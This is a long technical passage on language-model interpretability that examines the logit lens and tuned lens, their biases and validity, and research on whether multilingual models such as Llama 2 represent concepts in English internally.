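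Their new code captures the vector just before the final normalisation and normalises it once. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) avoids the problem by normalising a state only if it has not already come out of a normalisation layer. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a library with a built-in logit lens and tests that users can run on their own models. It wraps the original model code because rewritten versions can differ numerically from the original.

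Even the 2020 post seems to depart from the formula researchers now treat as standard. It describes its activations as coming "after layer norm, but before the learned point-wise transformation". Read literally, that description leaves out the gains, which determined whether the result was Paris or Rome in the earlier example.

### Output, belief or contents

The post's language suggests three constructs that the logit lens could measure. The first is the output in progress, which the post describes as a guess that converges on the final answer. The second is the model's current belief about the next token, which the post invokes when it describes what GPT "believes" after each step. The third is the contents of the hidden state, which the post takes the lens to show when it argues that the model does not keep its input.

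These interpretations lead to different predictions. If the lens measures the output in progress, its readings should resemble the model's final output distribution, which researchers can use as a criterion. If it measures belief, the reading should influence what the model does next, and perhaps also follow the rules of rational belief. If it measures contents, a word missing from the reading should also be missing from the hidden state. In the earlier Louvre example, a reading of "Paris" could be right about the contents but wrong about the output.

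Treating the lens's output as an inventory of the information in the activations was always the weakest interpretation. A lens detects information only if it lies along some token's row of the unembedding, and the post warned that the activations probably hold other information that token scores cannot reveal.

### The same formula on other models

The logit lens worked better on GPT-2 than on some other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from the open GPT-Neo models, and tried a variant that keeps the model's last layer and deletes only the layers between it and the one being read. Belrose and colleagues found that this helped only partly. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the variant gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The plain lens also did poorly on BLOOM and on OPT-125M, the smallest of Meta's OPT models.

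On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top word was often the input token in more than half the layers. After "the city of", for instance, the lens would return "of", which is hardly ever a plausible continuation. That reading may well be correct about the hidden state, since it suggests that the model still carries its input, but it is wrong as a prediction of the output. On GPT-2, the same formula had suggested that the model drops its input immediately. A researcher who compares lens readings from two models may therefore be comparing one model's upcoming output with the other's most recent input.

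Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens gives some words too much probability across the board. Let $p(v)$ be the probability that the model's final layer gives to token $v$, averaged over all positions in a large collection of text, and let $q_\ell(v)$ be the same average for the lens at layer $\ell$. The lens is unbiased if the two are equal for every token. The amount of bias is the KL divergence between the averages, in bits:

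$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}.$$

Suppose that there are only two words, "Paris" and "the", and two texts. The percentages below, all invented, are probabilities for "Paris".

| | Text A | Text B | Average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 80% | 20% | 50% | – |
| Lens that overrates "the" | 40% | 10% | 25% | 0.21 bits |
| Lens that swaps the texts | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0 bits |

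For the first lens, the bias is $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.25) + 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.75) \approx 0.21$ bits. The second lens is wrong about both texts but has no bias because its errors cancel, which shows that bias is a specific fault, separate from general inaccuracy.

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues measured a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A 4-bit bias means that the lens gives a typical word one sixteenth of the average probability that the model gives it, with words weighted by how often the model predicts them. For comparison, the bias between the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ in size by a factor of 75, was 0.0068 bits. The logit-lens figure comes from a model on which the lens was already known to work badly, and from the variant that keeps the last layer, so it doesn't show that the bias is as large on GPT-2. Still, it means that the lens's percentages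 can't be taken at face value on a new model without measuring the bias there.

### Whether the bias rules out belief

Belrose and colleagues draw a further conclusion, that one cannot interpret the sequence of readings as a belief that the model updates in response to evidence. The argument rests on a rule about rational belief. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow, and has no reason to distrust tomorrow's judgement, should be more confident now. In symbols, if $b_\ell(v)$ is a rational agent's probability for token $v$ at layer $\ell$, then

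$$b_\ell(v) = E\big[b_L(v) \mid \text{what the agent knows at layer } \ell\big].$$

Averaging both sides over all texts gives $q_\ell(v) = p(v)$, the condition for zero bias. A biased lens violates it.

Because of the violation, a gambler who set prices using the lens that overrates "the" would lose money. If he sold tickets that pay a dollar when the next word is "Paris", priced at the lens's probability for that word, a ticket would cost 40 cents on text A and 10 cents on text B, or 25 cents on average. If the model's final probabilities are accurate, "Paris" comes up half the time, so someone who bought a ticket on every text would gain an average of 25 cents per ticket without reading any of the texts.

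It can make sense to describe a model as having a belief midway, even though the later layers receive no new text and so no new evidence, because those layers still carry out more of the calculation. A person halfway through a long sum can also have expectations about the result. If those expectations always err in the same direction, the person could correct for the error without finishing the sum.

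The argument refutes the claim that logit-lens probabilities are the beliefs of a rational agent. That claim assumes both that the model updates rationally and that the lens reads its beliefs correctly, and the bias does not show which assumption is false. The model may have beliefs but not update them rationally, just as a shopper who underestimates the bill every week still has a belief about it. Or the lens may be at fault, since the hidden state might hold a well-calibrated expectation in coordinates that the unembedding misreads. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens, which adds a learned correction, has much lower bias, which shows that much of the problem lies in the decoding.

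Zero bias would not establish that the lens shows what the model believes, either. A lens that gave "Paris" a 50% probability on every text would be unbiased but carry no information about any of them.

On a less demanding notion, a belief is a state that pushes the output the way the lens reading indicates. Testing this requires an intervention, which Belrose and colleagues carried out on Pythia 160M. They found the ten directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens, replaced that part of the state with the corresponding part from another text, and ran the rest of the model. Then they compared the change in the lens's distribution with the change in the model's output. The two changes agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat less for the logit lens than for the tuned lens. This gives the less demanding notion some support, mostly near the end of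 the network, where few layers remain and a belief about the next token is hard to distinguish from the output itself.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The logit lens remains a standard tool. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives it to AI agents that investigate other models, and starts them with readings from ten prompts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses it to find where a model loses the correct answer when counting the letters in a word. Other researchers have used it to study whether multilingual models work internally in English, and as a baseline for newer methods such as the Jacobian lens, in the 2026 comparison on GPT-2.

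Evidence from the logit lens is strongest when a study claims only that a token is decodable and includes a control. Ruscio and Thompson tested 500 factual questions on each of their eight models and looked at the failures, where the correct answer's first token was not the model's top prediction. They counted the answer as readable if, in the middle layers, the lens scored it above every one of up to eight decoys, taken from the answers to other questions of the same kind. A readout with no information about the question would rank the answer above eight decoys about one time in nine. The answer was readable with the logit lens in 23 to 42% of the failures, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 15% for a probe they trained on random labels.

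The results for individual failures are less reliable than the overall rates. Ruscio and Thompson repeated the test with a version of the tuned lens and with a trained probe, and all three methods agreed that an answer was readable in only 10 to 16% of the failures. They therefore report whether an answer is decodable by a named method, and say that decodability should not count as a belief.

A readable correct answer was also not necessarily close to being chosen. The researchers paired each readable failure with an unreadable one in which the correct token had lost by a similar margin, and strengthened the correct token in both. When readability was measured with the logit lens, the readable answers won less often than the unreadable ones in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five. If a high reading in the middle layers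 meant that the answer was close to becoming the output, the readable answers should have won more often.

Comparisons of one word at one layer across different texts can also be valid when the lens is quite biased. In the table above, the lens that assigns too much probability to "the" still gives "Paris" four times as much probability on text A as on text B. Comparisons between words are riskier, because the lens may assign too much probability to one of them on every text.

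Claims about when a model settles on its answer are even riskier. Belrose and colleagues counted the layers Pythia 12B needed before its top prediction stopped changing, and correlated this with how long the model had taken to learn each example in training. They expected harder examples to need more layers and more training. The correlation was positive on all eleven reported tasks with the tuned lens, but negative on two of them with the logit lens. On one of those two, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens. A study using only the logit lens would have concluded that the model settles sooner on the harder pairs.

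The logit lens is least suited to showing that something is absent. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested whether interpretability tools could find harmless quirks that other researchers had trained into 19 small models. The lens's success correlated at 0.76 with the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Two of the models each showed their quirk in about 71% of cases, but the lens returned words related to the quirk more often for the one that could still converse normally. The training methods differed in many ways at once, so the correlation does not identify the cause. But an auditor who finds no trace of a quirk with the lens may have a model without the quirk, or one that has it but was damaged in other ways by its training.

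## Whether multilingual models think in English

About 90% of the text that Meta used to train its Llama 2 models was English, yet the models can also continue text in Chinese, Russian or French. A popular explanation is that such models work in English internally. According to a 2023 Estonian news story, the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes this as an example of a common but untested assumption, and tests the assumption with the logit lens.

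### Prompts with one right answer

It is hard to tell which language a lens reading belongs to in ordinary text, because tokens such as "an" occur in several languages. Wendler and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that have only one correct next word. A translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, adds a fifth French word, such as "fleur", and stops where the Chinese word for flower, 花, should come. A repetition prompt asks for a copy of a Chinese word, and a cloze prompt asks for the word missing from a Chinese sentence. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of both words directly from the lens. They also ran the tasks in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that begin with the same token as their English translation.

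On the translation and cloze tasks, the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In the first half of the layers, the lens gave almost no probability to either the English or the Chinese word. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, although the translation prompts contained no English. The Chinese word became more probable than the English word late in the network, and its probability spiked in the last five layers. When the 80-layer model translated into Chinese, the English word was the more probable of the two from layer 41 to layer 70. Mistral-7B, which is outside the Llama family, showed the same pattern.

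Repetition in Chinese was an exception, because the Chinese word's probability rose with the English word's or before it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own single-token words. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. Their Estonian results count against this explanation, because only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian words also overtook English ones in the middle layers when the smallest model copied them.

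### Concepts that lean towards English

Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that Llama 2 translates everything into English. They also measured how much of each hidden state the lens can detect. If $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding for token $t$, their measure, token energy, is

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t\,\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t}\,\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}.$$

The numerator is large when the hidden state points along the tokens' rows. The denominator scales the result so that $E$ would be about 1 for a typical row. In the largest model, $E$ stayed near 0.2 until layer 70 and rose to 0.3 as Chinese became dominant. Most of a middle-layer state therefore lay in directions that hardly affect the token scores, which could hold other information, such as which language to answer in.

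"Do Llamas Work in English?" concluded that the model's common internal language is "not English but concepts", and that these concepts are biased towards English because of the training data. The paper added that English could still be called a pivot, but a semantic rather than a lexical one. This position, here called English-leaning concepts, lies between two simpler ones: the English-pivot claim, that the model finds the English word and then translates it, and the neutral-concept claim, that the middle layers favour no language.

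### A readout that can only return words

The logit lens cannot distinguish between these claims because it only returns scores for tokens. No token means "flower, in no particular language", so if the middle layers hold such a concept, the lens will return the word whose unembedding row matches it best. In psychometric terms, this is a problem of content validity, since the possible readings leave out one of the states the researcher wants to tell apart. Discriminant evidence is also missing, because an English reading could come from the model's use of English or from a nuisance factor, the position of English words in its output space.

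An example with three coordinates, loosely based on a sketch by Wendler and colleagues, shows how this can happen. The first coordinate says how strongly a vector represents the concept of a flower. The second is positive for English and negative for Chinese. The third holds information that no word's row picks up. Let the row for "flower" be $(3, 1, 0)$ and the row for 花 be $(2, -2, 0)$. The English word has the larger first coordinate, as it might after training on far more English. Leaving out normalisation, the lens gives these readings:

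| What the hidden state contains | Coordinates | "flower" | 花 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept, in no language | (2, 0, 5) | 88% | 12% |
| The concept and English | (2, 1, 5) | 99% | 1% |
| The concept and Chinese | (2, −2, 5) | 2% | 98% |

The state in the top row contains nothing English, but the lens still gives "flower" a probability of 88%. This preference comes entirely from the unembedding. If the unembedding row for 花 also began with 3, the two words would tie. The gap between 88% and 99% doesn't help in practice, because nobody knows beforehand what a neutral state would score in a real model. A model that moved from the top row to the bottom row would produce the pattern Wendler and colleagues saw, English first and Chinese later, without using English.

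Languages can also be hard to tell apart by their tokens. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to models that reason in Japanese, but Japanese and Chinese share so many characters that it could only separate English tokens from non-English ones.

### Moving hidden states between prompts

Activation patching avoids the vocabulary problem. A researcher copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observes how the output changes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) did this in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, using 200 pairs of prompts on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In one pair, the source prompt was for translating "book" from German into Italian, and the target prompt was for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the source prompt into the same layer of the target run, one layer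 at a time.

Copying the state at layers 0 to 11 changed nothing, and the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. Copying it at layers 12 to 16 produced "lemon" in Italian, and from about layer 16 on, "book" in Italian. The state therefore carries the language of the answer from about layer 12, before it carries the concept. In the same model, the lens shows the target language clearly only in the last five of 32 layers, so it misses information that determines the output. The popular version is wrong if it means that the model chooses a language only in the last few layers, though the model may still find the specific word late.

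In a further experiment, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over five prompts with different non-English language pairs, such as German to Italian and Dutch to Finnish. They inserted the average where the target prompt had its own word to translate. The model translated the inserted concept, such as "book", into Chinese with a higher probability than when they used a single source prompt. If each language had its own representation of the concept, averaging across languages should have made the translation worse. Averaging over different example words within one language pair did not produce this gain. Mixing languages also helped in five other models, including Aya 23, a model trained to be multilingual.

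This is strong evidence that the representations are shared across languages, at least for simple, picturable words, but weaker evidence that they are neutral. If Llama 2 turned each language's word for "book" into the same English-coded concept, all five states would contain that code, and their average would work just as well. The experiment rules out a separate code for each input language, but not the English-pivot claim or English-leaning concepts.

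Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, patched whole-sentence translations in three newer models. They took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last-token state from the good run into the bad one. They also added a control that copied in a state from a good translation of an unrelated sentence. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, they scored the output against the correct English translation with chrF++, which measures character and word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100.

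| Layer of the copied state | Same sentence | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 17 | 36.1 | 31.8 |

The numbers are gains over the unpatched output. At layer 16, a state from any sentence switched the output to English, and which sentence the state came from mattered only from layer 17. Patching also affected the output's language just before its content in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, although the steps were less distinct in Llama. When the good run was in a language other than English, the output mostly switched only at layers 22 to 24, and in at most 44% of cases.

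Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as a default to English, which the model later replaces with the language it needs. But the good runs in this comparison came from prompts that asked for English, so the copied state may have carried that request. The control shows that the language signal is separate from the content of the sentence, but not that a model asked for Hindi begins by preparing an answer in English.

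### Steering with English vectors

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, report a result that is hard to reconcile with language-neutral concepts. They steered four large models towards topics such as animals by adding a vector to the hidden state while the model wrote a sentence. They built the vectors for 72 target words from example sentences in English, Dutch, French, German or Mandarin, and counted a success when the target word appeared in a coherent sentence. English vectors generally worked best, even compared with vectors built in the language the model was writing. They argue that if the concept space were universal, all languages should have worked about equally well.

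The result fits both the English pivot and English-leaning concepts, but it might also reflect the quality of the vectors. In Llama-3.1-70B, the English target words averaged 1.4 tokens and the German ones 2.1, so the English examples may have given a cleaner estimate of the same shared direction. English also doesn't always have an advantage. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text in Llama 3 with pairs such as "Good" and "Bad" in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, and found English about as effective as the language of the text.

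Schut and colleagues also used the logit lens on 720 sentences from each model, checking whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the layers before the model produced the word. The share of Mandarin words for which it did ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B to 71% in Gemma-2-27b. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Aya and Llama, prepositions and articles seldom did. This counts against the idea that a model composes an English sentence and translates it, since that sentence would include prepositions and articles too. The evidence is limited, however, because these words often lack a single English equivalent to look for. French "du", for instance, can mean "of the" or "some".

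### Models with a different main language

If the lean comes from training data, a model trained mainly on another language should lean towards that one. Wu and colleagues found this in Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese. When it processed English text, the lens gave more probability to Chinese in the middle layers and to English only near the end.

Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three models of equal size on 166 words and phrases. Llama 2 showed English in its middle layers, while Swallow, a version of Llama 2 trained further on mostly Japanese text, showed both English and Japanese. LLM-jp, trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese, showed hardly any English when it copied or filled in Japanese words. Its middle layers showed Japanese more strongly than English when it had to produce Chinese, and English more strongly when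 it had to produce French. "Models think in English" is therefore too general, but the results support the wider claim that concepts lean towards the languages that dominate training. Zhong and colleagues define "think" as giving higher lens probabilities to a language, so their statement that a model thinks in Japanese describes only the lens readings, not what produces them.

One of their observations involves more than a choice between synonyms. On questions whose answers differ between cultures, such as the month in which the Japanese school year starts, the middle layers at first favoured the answer that fitted the culture of the internal language. A neutral concept of April should not decode as a different month merely because English words lie nearby. However, they tested only a few such questions, and an early wrong answer could also come from the most common facts in the training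 data, whatever language the model represents them in.

Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to BLOOM, a model trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages, and found no dominant language in its middle layers, where the lens mostly returned symbols without a clear meaning. Sentences that were translations of each other had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did, which is evidence of a shared representation that the lens does not decode. The lack of a dominant language could mean that BLOOM's concepts are language-neutral. However, Belrose and colleagues had found that the logit lens works poorly on BLOOM in general, so the lens may have failed to detect a dominant language.

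### Readouts that disagree about the language

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, looked for convergent evidence by applying several readouts to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. They replicated the original pattern on word translation. Llama 2 gave English words substantial probability even though English was neither the source nor the target language. Aya-23 did this less, and Apertus, the most multilingual of the three, did it least.

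On open-ended prompts, the logit lens gave much more probability to English than the tuned lens did. The third readout fits one cluster of hidden states to each language and assigns each new state to a cluster, without using the vocabulary. This method also favoured the language of the prompt over English, most clearly in models with middling multilingual ability. In the two models whose training the researchers could follow, the clusters and the lens seldom agreed on the leading language at any stage.

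The disagreement undermines any claim that a hidden state as a whole is "in English", but it does not make the lens readings wrong. A state can lie among those that French text produces while the lens still scores "flower" above "fleur". The clusters are not a neutral check on the lens either. Bayazit and colleagues fitted them to states from text in each language, so they may respond to traces of the input. Like the lens, they also have no category for a concept without a language, so a state representing one could at best fall between several clusters. The researchers say that without a known correct answer they cannot determine which readout, if any, best reflects the model's computation.

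Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* that predictions inside reasoning models develop similarly across languages and broadly align with English. They take this to suggest an English-centred pathway. But if predictions develop similarly in all languages, those in each language will also resemble those in English. The alignment is evidence for an English-centred pathway only if other languages resemble English more than they resemble one another.

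The popular claim that multilingual models think in English is closest to literally true for AI agents that write out their plans. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents that translate a task into English, plan in English and then answer. Removing their translation tool made their behaviour less consistent across languages, after controlling for length, and the effect was larger in models that had used the tool more. Models told to reason in the task's language complied less than 1% of the time. These experiments examined text that the models write, so they don't show whether the hidden states behind it represent English words or concepts shared across languages.

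## The tuned lens and what its training objective makes it measure

Bayazit and colleagues found that the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the tuned lens did on the same hidden states. The two lenses use the same normalisation and unembedding, and differ only in a correction that the tuned lens learns for each layer. Belrose and colleagues introduced this correction in 2023 to reduce the logit lens's bias and make it work on more models. Because the correction is learned, the meaning of a tuned lens reading depends partly on the training objective.

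### Learning a correction for each layer

To make up for the average effect of the layers that the logit lens deletes, such as a lower score for "the" on every text, a lens can add a fixed vector $b_\ell$ to the hidden state. A fixed vector doesn't help when two layers represent the same information along different directions. Belrose and colleagues found signs of such drift in Pythia 12B, where the pattern of which coordinates vary together changed gradually with depth. Their lens therefore also multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

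$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

A multiplication by a matrix followed by the addition of a constant is called an affine map. The training procedure leaves the model's own weights alone and has four steps:

1. Set every $A_\ell$ to the identity matrix and every $b_\ell$ to zero.
2. Run the model on a batch of text and store the hidden state at each layer and the final output distribution $p$.
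3. Apply each layer's lens to its hidden state to get a distribution $q_\ell$, and calculate the KL divergence $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)$.
4. Change $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ slightly in the direction that lowers the average divergence, and repeat with new text.

Belrose and colleagues used 250 such updates with about 262,000 tokens each, which took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. They also tried learning a new unembedding for every layer. An unembedding has a row for each vocabulary token, so it is much larger than $A_\ell$. The learned unembeddings took longer to train and often predicted worse.

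The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output probabilities rather than to predict the next word in the text. Learning facts about language that the model never learned would therefore not lower the lens's training loss.

The earlier example with two texts and two words, "Paris" and "the", shows what this objective penalises. The percentages are again probabilities for "Paris".

| | Text A | Text B | Bias | Average KL divergence |
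|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 80% | 20% | – | – |
| Lens that overrates "the" | 40% | 10% | 0.21 bits | 0.27 bits |
| Lens that swaps the texts | 20% | 80% | 0 bits | 1.20 bits |
| Lens that always gives 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 0.28 bits |

The lens that swaps the texts has no bias but by far the worst training loss, because the loss compares the distributions text by text. The lens that always gives 50% has almost as low a loss as the one that overrates "the", although its output does not depend on the text. Learning how often the model predicts each word can therefore lower the loss a lot even when the lens extracts nothing from the hidden state.

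### Checking a trained lens

Two fidelity checks follow from the starting point. Before training, the lens must return exactly the logit-lens reading. After training, it should still reproduce the model's output at the last layer, because the identity matrix is already the best map there.

The middle layers have no known correct answer, so the main check there is the held-out loss, the average divergence on text not used in training. It should be lower than the logit lens's loss on the same text, because training started from the logit lens. A higher value points to a bug, a learning rate that is too large, or overfitting. The tester should calculate this loss with separate code. KL divergence is not symmetric, so a program that reverses the two distributions will train a different lens, but its own loss will still fall.

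*What do your logits know?* (2026) follows this procedure closely. It trains its lenses with Belrose and colleagues' settings on one part of the Pile, a large open collection of text, and evaluates them on 16.4 million tokens from another part. But its experiments include questions about images, such as whether a picture contains a gray sphere, and a low loss on held-out text is weaker evidence of the lenses' accuracy on those questions.

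*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when an open model can help explain a closed one, trained its lenses on yes-or-no questions instead. It compared them with the logit lens on 100 held-out prompts and found no sign that the choice of lens mattered much to its results. It calls this comparison exploratory because it covered only one random seed and a few layers.

Researchers also have to report whether the lens keeps the model's last layer. Belrose and colleagues left it out for most models but kept it for GPT-Neo. They tried both versions on BLOOM 560M, and the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens either way.

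### Results from 2023

Belrose and colleagues compared the tuned lens with the logit lens by perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity across the models they tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. It also had much lower bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

They then applied each layer's correction to the other layers of Pythia 12B. The loss usually rose only slightly for nearby layers, and rose more between layers whose hidden states varied in less similar ways (a rank correlation of −0.78). This supports the idea of gradual drift, but it also means a program may get a fairly good held-out loss even if it reads the neighbouring layer by mistake.

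A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, almost as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On text like LLaMA's training data, the LLaMA lens's divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher, and on a set of conversations the two lenses did not differ significantly.

A control in the paper's appendix shows how the learned correction can make readings look more meaningful than they are. Some researchers interpret a model's weights by passing directions taken from them through a lens and looking for a common theme in the top words. Belrose and colleagues scored such lists by how similar the words were to one another, and compared the real weights with randomly shuffled ones. These are their average scores for one set of directions from the attention weights of a small Pythia model:

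| | Real weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.116 | 0.070 |
| Tuned lens | 0.167 | 0.116 |

Shuffled weights scored as high with the tuned lens as real weights did with the logit lens. Switching from the logit lens to the tuned lens raised the score for real weights by 0.050, but it widened the gap between real and shuffled weights by only about 0.004.

### Erasing directions from the lens and the model

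A lens could predict the model's output well from information the model never uses. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that most influence the lens's output and then checks whether they also influence the model's.

The first step is to define how much a direction $v$ influences a function $f$ of the hidden state. The researchers replace the state's component along $v$ with its average over the dataset, and measure how far the output of $f$ moves:

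$$\sigma(v; f) = E_h\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big],$$

where $r(h,v)$ is the edited state. They use the average rather than zero because a component may have a large constant value that later layers rely on. Setting it to zero would then disrupt the model even if the component carried no information about the text.

Next, they search for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Finally, they erase each direction from the model's hidden states, at all token positions at once, and run the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but hardly affected the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and erasing any of the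 directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

These numbers measure only the size of each effect. A direction could still raise "Paris" in the lens and "Rome" in the model, so the researchers also tested stimulus-response alignment. They did this in the swap experiment on Pythia 160M described earlier, using ten directions from causal basis extraction. The stimulus is the change in the lens's distribution after the swap, and the response is the change in the model's output.

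To compare the change in the lens's output with the change in the model's, they take the logarithm of each word's new probability divided by its old one. They then subtract each list's weighted average and calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists, weighting each word by its probability in the model's original output. The invented example below pairs one change in the lens with two possible changes in the model.

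| Word | Lens | Model, first case | Model, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 25% → 50% | 50% → 70% | 50% → 50% |
| Rome | 50% → 25% | 25% → 10% | 25% → 10% |
| blue | 25% → 25% | 25% → 20% | 25% → 40% |
| Alignment with the lens | – | 1.00 | 0.62 |

In the first case, the lens and the model both shift from Rome towards Paris. In the second, the model shifts from Rome towards blue, and the alignment drops. The tuned lens had scored somewhat higher than the logit lens on this measure at every layer.

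Together, the two tests are good evidence that the tuned lens uses features that affect the model's output and gets the direction of their effect roughly right. They don't establish whether a word in the lens's reading is already part of the hidden state.

### Contents and forecasts

Training rewards any affine map that predicts the model's output from the hidden state. The lens can therefore return either a word that the state already represents or a word that later layers usually produce from what the state represents.

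Suppose a feature "France" is present in the hidden state in 5% of contexts. A later layer writes "Paris" only if "France" is present and the text asks for a capital. The model represents that request at another token position, which the lens doesn't read. The request is present in 80% of the contexts with "France" and 1% of the others. In 10,000 contexts, the counts are:

| | Capital requested | No capital requested | Total |
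|---|---|---|---|
| "France" present | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| "France" absent | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |

The model writes "Paris" in the 400 contexts in the top left cell and nowhere else. Let $F$, $C$ and $P$ be 1 when "France", the request and "Paris" are present and 0 otherwise, so that $P = F \times C$. A least-squares regression of $P$ on $F$ has the slope

$$\frac{400}{500} - \frac{0}{9{,}500} = 0.8.$$

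The average derivative instead measures how much "Paris" would increase, on average, if "France" were slightly stronger and everything else stayed the same. Since $P = F \times C$, the derivative is $C$, which is 1 in the 495 contexts that ask for a capital and 0 in the rest. Its average is $495/10{,}000$, or about 0.05.

At the layer the lens reads, the hidden state contains "France" and nothing about "Paris". A lens fitted by regression would still return a strong reading for "Paris", even in the 100 contexts where the model never computes "Paris". If the residual stream carries "France" unchanged to the last layer, the regression slope is 1 for "France" and 0.8 for "Paris". The average derivatives are 1 and 0.05, so they distinguish the word in the hidden state from the word that often follows.

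This example uses least squares instead of the tuned lens's actual objective, the KL divergence, because the least-squares slope is easy to calculate by hand. With a single on-or-off feature, the KL objective gives the same forecast. Given only that "France" is present, the best probability for "Paris" is the average probability the model assigns to it in those contexts, which is 80% if the model is certain each time.

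The slope and the average derivative differ (0.8 versus 0.05) because requests for capitals are much more common when "France" is present. If these requests were equally common with and without it, both measures would equal the frequency of the requests. Gurnee and colleagues cite a more general result, Stein's lemma, by which regression and average derivatives agree if the hidden state has a Gaussian distribution and the output depends smoothly on that state alone. In the example, the output also depends on a correlated signal outside that state.

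Both numbers depend on the choice of texts. If only 20% of the "France" contexts were prompts for a capital, the regression slope would fall to 0.2 and the average derivative to about 0.02, with no change in the model. A tuned lens trained only on yes-or-no questions might therefore learn different associations from one trained on the Pile.

The causal tests could not detect this problem. Erasing the "France" direction would lower the probability of "Paris" in the lens's output and, in 400 of the 500 contexts, in the model's output too. "France" would therefore count as influential for both, and the two outputs would mostly change in the same direction.

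### Finding intermediate steps

If the tuned lens predicts what later layers will compute, it should be poor at revealing the intermediate steps toward an answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, comparing the tuned lens with the logit lens and their own Jacobian lens, which uses average derivatives. In one example, the model had to get from "Mars" to "red". The Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but it returned fragments such as "vah" lower down. The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. "Mars" appeared in its output at some layers but never ranked first.

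For a systematic comparison, they collected six sets of prompts, including multi-step questions, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. They counted the concept as recovered if it was among a lens's top $k$ words at any layer, and combined the results for different values of $k$ into one score.

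The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step questions and word associations and large on the other four. The tuned lens scored below both and recovered almost nothing on word associations and poetry, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

Interventions supported the same conclusion. On the multi-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction. Swapping one intermediate concept for another also changed the model's answer more often when the swap used the Jacobian lens's directions.

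Poor training cannot easily explain the tuned lens's low scores, because the tuned lens predicted the model's next token better than the other two lenses at every depth, and the Jacobian lens predicted it worst. The researchers who ran the comparison had invented the Jacobian lens, and they chose prompts that test what it is meant to find. This calls for some caution about the size of the Jacobian lens's lead, but it does not explain why the logit lens also beat the tuned lens.

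In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the learned constant $b_\ell$, its readings there nearly matched the logit lens's, which were mostly noise. The tuned lens's better predictions in those layers came from the constant, which is the same for every text. Similarly, the lens in the first table that always gives 50% can achieve a fairly low loss.

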